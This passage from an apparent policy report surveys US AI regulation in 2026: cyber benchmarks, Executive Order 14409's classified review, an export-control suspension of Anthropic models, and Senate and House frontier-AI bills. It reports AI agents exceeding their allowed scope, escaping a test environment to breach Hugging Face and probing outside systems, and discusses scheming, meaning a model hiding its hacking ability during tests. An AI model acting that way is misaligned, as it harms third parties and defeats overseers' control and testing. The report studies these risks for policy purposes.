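Both cyber benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, are public, which is another weakness. A developer could train a model on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it much better at hacking unfamiliar software. CAISI keeps some benchmarks private for this reason. On CAISI's private software engineering benchmark, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it above the newer Opus 4.7 on standard coding benchmarks.

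The published capability tests also show what a model can do by itself, which is close to the kind of cyberattack that SB 53 covers. They do not measure uplift, which would require comparing people working with the model to similar people working without it. On November 24, the center released draft guidance on evaluating uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027.

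Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued after the May agreements that capability tests are only as good as their assumptions about attackers. He said CAISI should "define, and publish, what it's testing for," Cybersecurity Dive reported. The later assessments partly do this by describing the tasks and scoring in detail, but they don't specify what score should worry a government or how it should respond.

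Outsiders also cannot check most of CAISI's work, because it has published only a handful of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026. Because developers control access, CAISI also has a reason to keep them content. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that closer ties could bring the center more influence and money.

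The center published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September and its guidance on uplift in November, so the same story exaggerated when it said that the center had stopped publishing its research. The concern is better founded for US models, because the public has seen their cyber scores mostly in reports about their Chinese competitors.

### Bills to give CAISI a basis in law

The Commerce Department set up CAISI on its own authority, so a future secretary could rename it again, change its mission or close it. In 2024 senators tried to establish its predecessor in law through the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

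In the House, the main bill of this kind is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026, sending it to the full House. The committee's Republicans say the bill is meant to help identify and reduce AI risks and to improve coordination between government and industry. Their summary doesn't mention any power to block a model's release. The committee added to the bill work on standards for AI agents and an instruction for CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously.

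Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed one amendment to raise CAISI's authorized funding to $100 million, ten times its reported annual allocation, and another to let it hire enough technical experts to do its job, but he withdrew both. Other House bills would go further and give CAISI a role in auditing or licensing frontier models.

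## Executive Order 14409 and its classified cyber benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the only US federal instrument that singles out AI models for their hacking ability alone. It does not consider training computation, the developer's revenue, deaths or losses, or other dangerous abilities such as designing pathogens. A small company's model could therefore qualify if it hacked well enough, even if far larger models did not.

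The test behind the order is classified, unlike the tests that CAISI publishes, and the government has not disclosed the threshold score. Participation is voluntary, but ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models offline. Critics have since disputed that participation is voluntary.

### Section 3, step by step

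Much of the order concerns defense. Agencies must harden federal networks and set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate to find and patch software flaws. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers section 3 the most consequential part for AI developers. That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to create a test and a framework for using it. The NSA handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks.

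Subsection (a) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI ..." and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The wording leaves it unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, though most readers assume both.

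The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or specify whether a model must find flaws, write exploits or take over a whole network to have them. Its predecessor, Executive Order 14110, at least mentioned finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The choice of skill could determine which models qualify, because the leading US models ranked differently on CAISI's two cyber benchmarks. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that CAISI has no role in the order. However, the agencies must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, so CAISI's work could still inform the test indirectly.

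Subsection (b) describes the voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"; and
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often described a 30-day review before public release. A developer that planned to give partners a model on October 1 would open it to the government on September 1 at the earliest. The public release would come later, on a date the order does not specify. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* raises the possibility that a developer and the government might agree never to release a model more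 widely.

The order does not define "trusted partner" either. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example, and another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The aim seems to be to give defenders a head start on attackers, as in Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April.

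The order ties government access to a planned release, so the 30 days would never begin for models a developer doesn't plan to release, which may include some of its most capable ones. One of the models in the July breach of Hugging Face was an internal prototype of this kind. The developer could still ask the government about such a model, but nothing in the order would prompt it to.

Subsection (c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not stop an agency from requiring a license under another law. Just Security argues that, even without this subsection, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system through the order, because the order does not invoke any statute that would allow one.

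### From 90 days to 30

A draft that circulated in May gave the government up to 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected it after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to hold off and dropped his opposition once the limit fell to 30 days.

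Accounts differ on whether the draft review was compulsory. The Next Web called it mandatory, while EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* described it as a request that developers could decline. The second account seems more plausible because a compulsory review would have needed a legal basis. If it is right, industry won a shorter review in June, but the review was already voluntary.

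Thirty days is a short time for this work. The Brennan Center notes that government testers and a developer may disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and that the order does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before they agree. CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and in June the White House was proposing to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that storing sensitive details about the most capable models in federal systems would make those systems a target for hackers.

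### The export-control directive of June 12

On June 12, long before the classified test was due, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, and the related but more capable Mythos 5. The company's statement, reprinted in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, described an export-control directive to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all of its customers to be sure of complying. It said the letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

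US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export. An online service that is subject to export controls and does not know its users' nationalities therefore has little choice but to block everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

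The new benchmark did not yet exist, so the directive did not rest on a score from it. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently warned the government that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. If so, the concern was as much about a weak safeguard as about a dangerous ability. Executive Order 14409 does not mention safeguards, and it gives Commerce only a consulting role in designing the benchmark.

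Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk, which covers federal technology. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, 19 days after the letter arrived.

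### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 and had planned to open it to everyone. Instead, at the government's request, it announced a limited preview on June 26 for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the company did not think such vetting should become the norm but considered complying the best way to reach a wider release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

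The arrangement resembled the order's framework in giving selected partners early access, but the framework did not officially exist yet. In early August, De Mooy (2026) reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organizations had early access, and found no published criteria for choosing them.

### The framework of August

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, on or close to the deadline, and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Two months later the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose work depends on early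 access to American models. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

A developer that takes part presumably learns the terms that apply to it, but everyone else must rely on the text of the order and the events of June and July.

### The SI Force and its December deadline

In October, a second body began making demands of AI developers. This was the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form during testing, none of which the department had processed. In its first action, the SI Force then told all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the story for Axios in *Anthropic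 breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the SI Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty for ignoring it.

The SI Force also follows up on an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, questioned at the time how anyone would enforce it. The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance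 review by an independent committee of its board.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Unlike Executive Order 14409, the pledges apply to a company because it signed them, regardless of its models' hacking scores. They therefore cover Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which did not sign.

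### Is this licensing in practice?

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalizes it for going ahead without permission. The administration maintains that no such system exists. The order calls the framework voluntary and disclaims licensing. OpenAI agreed to a request, and Commerce's action against Anthropic relied on existing export powers and ended in less than three weeks.

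Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, made the opposing case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that none of the government's steps would be a licensing regime by itself, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, the action against Anthropic threatens every other developer, so their compliance is not really voluntary. OpenAI announced its limited preview exactly two weeks after Anthropic received the letter.

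Conner, who works at a progressive think tank, objects to the government having power over dangerous models without published rules, because officials could use it to favor friendly companies or to demand changes in what a model says about politics. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

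Some on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime, a view its author already held when Trump signed it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because the government acted after release and without clear criteria.

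Transformer also suspected that the June directive stemmed from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. The department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models, and a federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute was behind the directive. If it was, the directive would be evidence of a grudge against one company rather than of a new system. The treatment of GPT-5.6 makes that explanation less convincing, or at least incomplete. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took that treatment as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case.

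The administration is right about the law, since Section 3 does not require developers to submit anything. But Conner's description better fits what happened in June and July. OpenAI changed a planned launch and waited for approval just after seeing a competitor lose access to its own product overnight. It is harder to tell whether the description still fits, because the framework is secret. The clearest test would be a developer refusing the review and releasing a highly capable model anyway, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did.

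### The case for a secret threshold

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. As with CAISI's private benchmarks, secrecy keeps developers from training on the tasks. It also makes tuning a model to score just below the threshold harder. Publishing the tasks might also reveal unpatched flaws or attack methods that the NSA wants to keep secret. De Mooy, who is critical of the framework, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

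These reasons are weaker for withholding a description of the threshold. De Mooy compares it with US export controls, which for decades have used published limits, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware. Companies could work out their obligations from these numbers while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Similarly, the NSA could announce that it will review any model able to attack a simulated corporate network without human help, while keeping the network itself secret. Borderline cases would remain, but most developers would have a rough idea of whether their models would be reviewed.

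Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. This probably works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which talk to the government regularly and know that their best models are candidates. It works less well for a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on exploits, which may not realize that its model could qualify. The answer also comes late, and De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model.

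No capability trigger, even a public one, can fully provide the certainty De Mooy wants, because developers do not know exactly how well a model will hack until they test it. A compute threshold does provide it, but can miss a small model that is good at hacking. She suggests a public screen, based on computation or capability, to warn developers that a review is likely, and a classified test to decide.

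How much the secrecy matters depends on the dispute over licensing. A developer that can decline without consequences loses little by not knowing whether its model is covered, but if declining could lead to an export ban, the developer has to comply with a rule it cannot read. It would also have trouble challenging a decision, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. De Mooy proposes giving developers written reasons and an appeal to another authority, and allowing them to release a model when the review period expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power to restrict it.

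The answer also matters to Anthropic's customers, who lost Fable 5 without warning in June, and to Congress, which cannot check whether the NSA holds every company to the same standard. De Mooy asks for annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The government could publish these figures without revealing any of the test's questions.

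## Senate frameworks and bills, 2024 to 2026

Executive Order 14409 gives the government no legal power to stop a developer from releasing an AI model. Congress could create that power, and senators have proposed it in several forms since 2024, but none has become law. The earliest proposal listed cyberattack as one of four threats. The main bill of 2025 does not contain the word "cyber", although its sponsors now cite hacking by AI agents as a reason to pass it.

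### The 2024 framework and the bill that followed

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for what they called extreme risks from AI, limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would apply only to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and were either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

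The reference to cybersecurity did little to widen the framework's coverage. The framework already covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers of specialized security tools rarely use close to that much computation. It would not have covered a small model built specifically for hacking.

Developers of covered models would have had to notify the government before training, protect the models against theft and get a license before deployment. License terms could vary with risk, so a developer might be allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model but offer a more dangerous one only to vetted customers. Anthropic later chose a similar restriction for Claude Mythos Preview. The senators left open who would issue the licenses, suggesting a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

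In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired at the same time.

### How S. 2938 would work

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took up the subject in September 2025 with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described this threshold as deliberately high, to cover frontier models but not routine commercial AI.

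California's SB 53 uses the same number but reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. S. 2938 has no revenue test, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. A small company that heavily fine-tunes someone else's very large open-weight model could therefore have the same duties as the company that trained it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of a covered system, but Congress would have to enact a joint resolution approving it.

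The bill would require covered developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, to give the department what it needs for the program, which can include code, training data and weights. CAISI, by contrast, needs developers' consent for access. The department's tests would be classified, and its attempts to get around a model's safeguards would have to match or exceed those it expects in the real world. The bill calls for red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors," a more demanding standard than the public jailbreaks CAISI has used in its published safeguard tests.

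A developer that does not comply with the federal bill may not give anyone outside the company access to its system, including by publishing the weights. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. A developer that refused to take part, released its model and kept it available for 90 days would owe at least $90 million. Under SB 53, California can seek at most $1 million per violation.

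However, the ban on deployment depends on whether a developer cooperates, not on the test results. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after a report found it highly capable of attacking power stations. In this respect S. 2938 is weaker than the licensing that Romney and his colleagues proposed. The department might still be able to delay a release by testing slowly, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not specify whether a developer has to wait for the result.

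### Where cyberattack fits in S. 2938

The purpose of the tests is to estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident." The bill lists six kinds, and a cyberattack could come under most of them:

| Kind of incident in S. 2938 | A cyber event that might fit |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Agents leave a test environment and break into another company's servers |
| Risk of weaponization by foreign adversaries, designated terrorist groups abroad or other enemies of the US government | A foreign intelligence service could use the model to write exploits |
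| Threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure | An attack disrupts part of the power grid |
| Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets | Hacking of private messages on a very large scale, perhaps |
| Scheming, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators | A model hides its hacking ability during a test |
| An attempt at any of these | A failed intrusion into a power company |

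Unlike SB 53's clause on cyberattack, the item on weaponization covers a person who uses a model as a tool. None of the items requires a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and the weaponization item requires only a risk.

The list covers ordinary crime less well. For example, a gang might use a model to steal a clothing chain's customer records and demand a ransom. The gang is probably not an adversary of the US government in the sense intended, although a lawyer could argue otherwise. The stores are not critical infrastructure, which federal law limits to systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. If the model followed the gang's instructions, there was no loss of control either.

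The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the list in S. 2938 much better. OpenAI's agents operated "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators," which is one of the bill's descriptions of a loss of control. But the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because the list covers what the Energy Department would test for, and the bill contains no duty to report incidents.

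The breach also involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the bill is weak on such models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regretted that it does not require disclosure before training or internal use. A company still becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run," so the department could ask it for information at that stage. But the department would first have to know about the training run, and the bill does not oblige the company to announce it. A company could also argue that a model used only by its own staff is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce."

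### Terms with no agreed measurement

Engineers can calculate training computation, but they have no agreed way to measure most of the dangers in S. 2938. For example, the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario lists seven kinds of behavior, any one of which is enough, and only the last mentions harm. One of the seven is behaving contrary to instructions. A customer service chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French would meet that description, and every AI system in use would meet it at some point.

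The likelihood of a cyberattack is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that it depends on people as well as on the model. In simplified form:

chance of a successful attack = chance that an adversary tries × chance that the attempt works

Capability tests measure only the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and only on simulated targets. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of simulated attacks and real networks are equally easy to attack. If there is a 1% chance that a capable adversary uses the model against a particular network this year, the chance of a successful attack is 0.6%. If the chance of an attempt is 50%, the chance of a successful attack is 30%. Testing the model will not show which estimate is closer, though an intelligence agency may have a view.

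The sponsors' answer is in the bill's statement of purposes, which describes the program as a way to gather evidence so that Congress can regulate "on the basis of empirical testing." The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include standards, certification and licensing, and would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors' answer is reasonable for a testing program, because a vague list of dangers does limited harm when it mainly guides research, and scientists may well produce better definitions.

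The same answer would not work for a prohibition. S. 2938 defines "artificial superintelligence" by three characteristics, all of which a system must have or be easily modified to have:

- it can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human performance in most domains; and
- it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

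S. 2938 would only have the department study how close AI systems are to this point and propose responses, which could include nationalization. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI. It would also pause the development of advanced AI, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and outlaw systems that have any of a list of "precursor" traits, so developers would need to know exactly when a model acquires one. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI systems already in use. By then Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban has become law.

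### The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In OpenAI's case, these systems included US and Australian government websites. In a letter obtained by Axios (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), Hawley and Blumenthal demanded that congressional leaders hold a vote on S. 2938. They argued that the incidents had removed any doubt that AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure."

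Meanwhile, a more powerful group of senators was negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Thune and Klobuchar had been among the sponsors of S. 3312, a 2023 bill on AI innovation and accountability. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023) reproduces its text.

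Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized Reuters' reporting on the new talks, which drew on Senate aides and others. The bill would apply to the models with the most advanced capabilities, which Reuters took to mean those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and had not published any text.

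Court review would be a real change from Executive Order 14409, and it is one of Adam Conner's conditions for giving the government such a power.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover cyberattacks. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with the other two on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and he did not mention hacking. Those may have been only examples, but if he meant a complete list, the bill would give the government power over models that can design a pathogen but not over models that can shut down a hospital system. That would be odd, since hacking ability is the only danger the administration's review considers, and the summer's incidents all involved it. Even if the bill covers cyberattacks, the word "catastrophic" could exclude most of them, as it does in SB 53.

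The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Twenty organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, went further in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws (ARI, 2026). The reported draft would override state AI laws.

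The letter's demand for government standards points to a weakness in a duty of care, which leaves the developer to decide how much protection is enough, though a court or regulator may decide later that it was wrong. A standard would tell the developer in advance, for example, that a model able to attack a corporate network unaided must have safeguards that survive a certain kind of red-teaming. But someone has to write that standard and keep updating it, because the best models' hacking scores change within months. A duty of care adapts more easily, which may be why the negotiators preferred it.

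The talks did not produce a bill before the midterm elections. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce one within a week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action had essentially closed. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that his chamber would not act before its long recess. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

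### Senator Schiff's proposals and the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had begun with a bill to let AI developers share information about threats. He proposed it in July with the Republican senator Jim Banks and colleagues in the House. The summary from Schiff's office (2026) cites as the bill's model the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which companies and government agencies have exchanged information about hacking for a decade. The bill would also let developers agree with one another to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, provided that their only purpose was to reduce security risks and they gave written notice first.

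Agreements of this kind between competitors can lead to antitrust suits. In September, after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow their AI development, four subscribers to AI services sued both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, for allegedly breaking antitrust law. Schiff's bill might not have helped the companies, because its provision on delays covers the deployment of models, while the pledges concerned the pace of development.

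In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that Congress should require them at every such company. On December 3 he introduced the MONITOR Act. The press release, which Targeted News Service carried, presented the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

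*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluation system, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. Like the two main House bills on frontier AI, MONITOR would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

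Licensing goes further than the power to block that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune discussed. Under a power to block, a developer may release its model unless the government intervenes, so a dangerous model can be released if an overworked agency misses the problem. Licensing makes the developer wait for approval, so an overworked agency would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Waiting could also harm cyber defense, because defenders may need a new model to find flaws in their software before attackers do. The 2024 framework's idea of licensing a risky model for vetted customers only would reduce that harm.

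If independent organizations ran the tests, the government would not need to hire many more specialists, which matters because CAISI's budget is small. But outside testers may not know about the classified cyberattack methods available to the National Security Agency (NSA). A model could then pass its verifier's tests while the NSA still had concerns about it, and the regulator would have to decide whose judgment to follow.

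MONITOR, S. 2938 and the Sanders bill will lapse if they have not passed by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should improve the chances of a new version of MONITOR. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

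## House bills, from the Great American AI Act draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23. Both take most of their definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons that a model might help someone build, so it covers some attacks that a human directs.

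By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, and three other representatives had drafted a stronger bill, the SAFE AI Act. Neither text would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have, and that was its most disputed part. None of the four texts has become law.

### The June discussion draft

Two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Obernolte and Trahan published an op-ed in Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They called the order's voluntary review an important step but wanted Congress to set national rules.

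The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* runs to 269 pages, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and much of it concerns jobs, education and research. Its section on frontier models lists the same three ways a model could cause a catastrophe as California's SB 53: helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, and evading control. The draft does not mention cyber weapons, so, like SB 53, it leaves out a human attacker with a very good AI assistant.

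The draft is also broader than SB 53 in two other ways. Help with a weapon doesn't have to be "expert-level" to count, as long as it is unavailable to the public, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. Suppose a model running by itself carries out 400 ransomware attacks that cost the victims $3 million each, or $1.2 billion in total. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that these are 400 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion, whereas the June draft arguably allows the losses to be added together. The FRONTIER Act again requires a single incident.

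The draft would also give CAISI, the government's civilian tester of AI models, a basis in law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put the proposed funding at $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million. (The Associated Press later reported $10 million.) The center's tasks would include examining safeguards that protect AI systems from cyberattack and safeguards against people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "energy-security" threats.

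A separate program would set up AI testbeds, which agencies could use to measure how well a model hacks by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's federal model testing as voluntary, so the results would depend on developers' cooperation, as CAISI's do now. The draft's cybersecurity title is mostly about defense. It would support the maintainers of critical open-source software and renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, whose information-sharing rules Senator Schiff used as a template.

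### What "cyber weapon" adds

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model can create a catastrophic risk if it helps develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon and that help is not publicly available. The sponsors added cyber weapons to the list between the printed texts of June 2 and July 22. Hugging Face disclosed its breach in that period, but the breach does not explain the addition very well, because OpenAI's agents acted by themselves and the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks already covered that.

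The addition matters when a person directs the attack. If a criminal used a model to write self-spreading malware, released it into a payment network and caused $2 billion in losses, SB 53 would not apply, because a human directed the attack. The FRONTIER Act probably would, because the model helped to develop the weapon. But the bill covers only help with making or releasing an attack tool. If the model only advised the criminal on which employees to trick and what to tell them, there may be no weapon, so the bill may not apply.

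The bill defines neither "cyber weapon" nor "cyberattack". A court could read "cyber weapon" narrowly, as malware built to destroy things, like the Stuxnet worm that wrecked centrifuges in an Iranian uranium plant. Ransomware might then not count, because criminals use it to make money. A court could also read the term as any working exploit, which would include code that security researchers write every day. The threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would still exclude most of that work. But a developer has to decide in advance which abilities to test for, and the two readings lead to quite different tests.

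The phrase "not publicly available" is harder to apply to hacking than to nerve agents, because so much hacking knowledge is public. The bill also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a rival chatbot does not count as a public source. Under this test, a model adds nothing by repeating a published exploit, but it clearly adds something if it finds an unknown flaw and writes an exploit for it. Many real cases fall in between. For example, a model might adapt a published exploit to one hospital's network, producing a working attack that is not itself public.

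This test also differs from one based on uplift, meaning how much difference a model's help makes. An untrained person could gain a great deal from a model that explains public material and corrects mistakes. The FRONTIER Act might not count that help, because its test is whether the help was available elsewhere.

### Reporting a loss of control

The FRONTIER Act departs further from SB 53 in its list of critical safety incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the federal bill lists "loss of control of such model" with no further condition. The bill also lists unauthorized access to a model's weights without further condition, so a developer would have to report a theft by hackers even if no one had misused the stolen model. The deadline is 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe the incident happened, compared with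 15 days in California.

An agent that left its test environment and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, would very likely count, though the bill does not define "loss of control". A developer could therefore argue that it kept control as long as it could switch the agents off, while a cautious lawyer might report every agent that ignores an instruction.

The June draft had no injury requirement either, and its list of reportable incidents also included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that covers every jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer, so a large developer could have had to file thousands of reports. The FRONTIER Act replaced this item with two from SB 53, one on catastrophic harm and one on a model that deceives its developer.

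The list still omits ordinary AI-assisted crime. If a gang used a model to build ransomware and took $20 million from a hospital chain, the developer would not have to report it, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and the harm was not catastrophic. The term "cyber weapon" does not change this, because it affects reporting only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or when losses exceed $1 billion.

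### Developer tiers by revenue and spending

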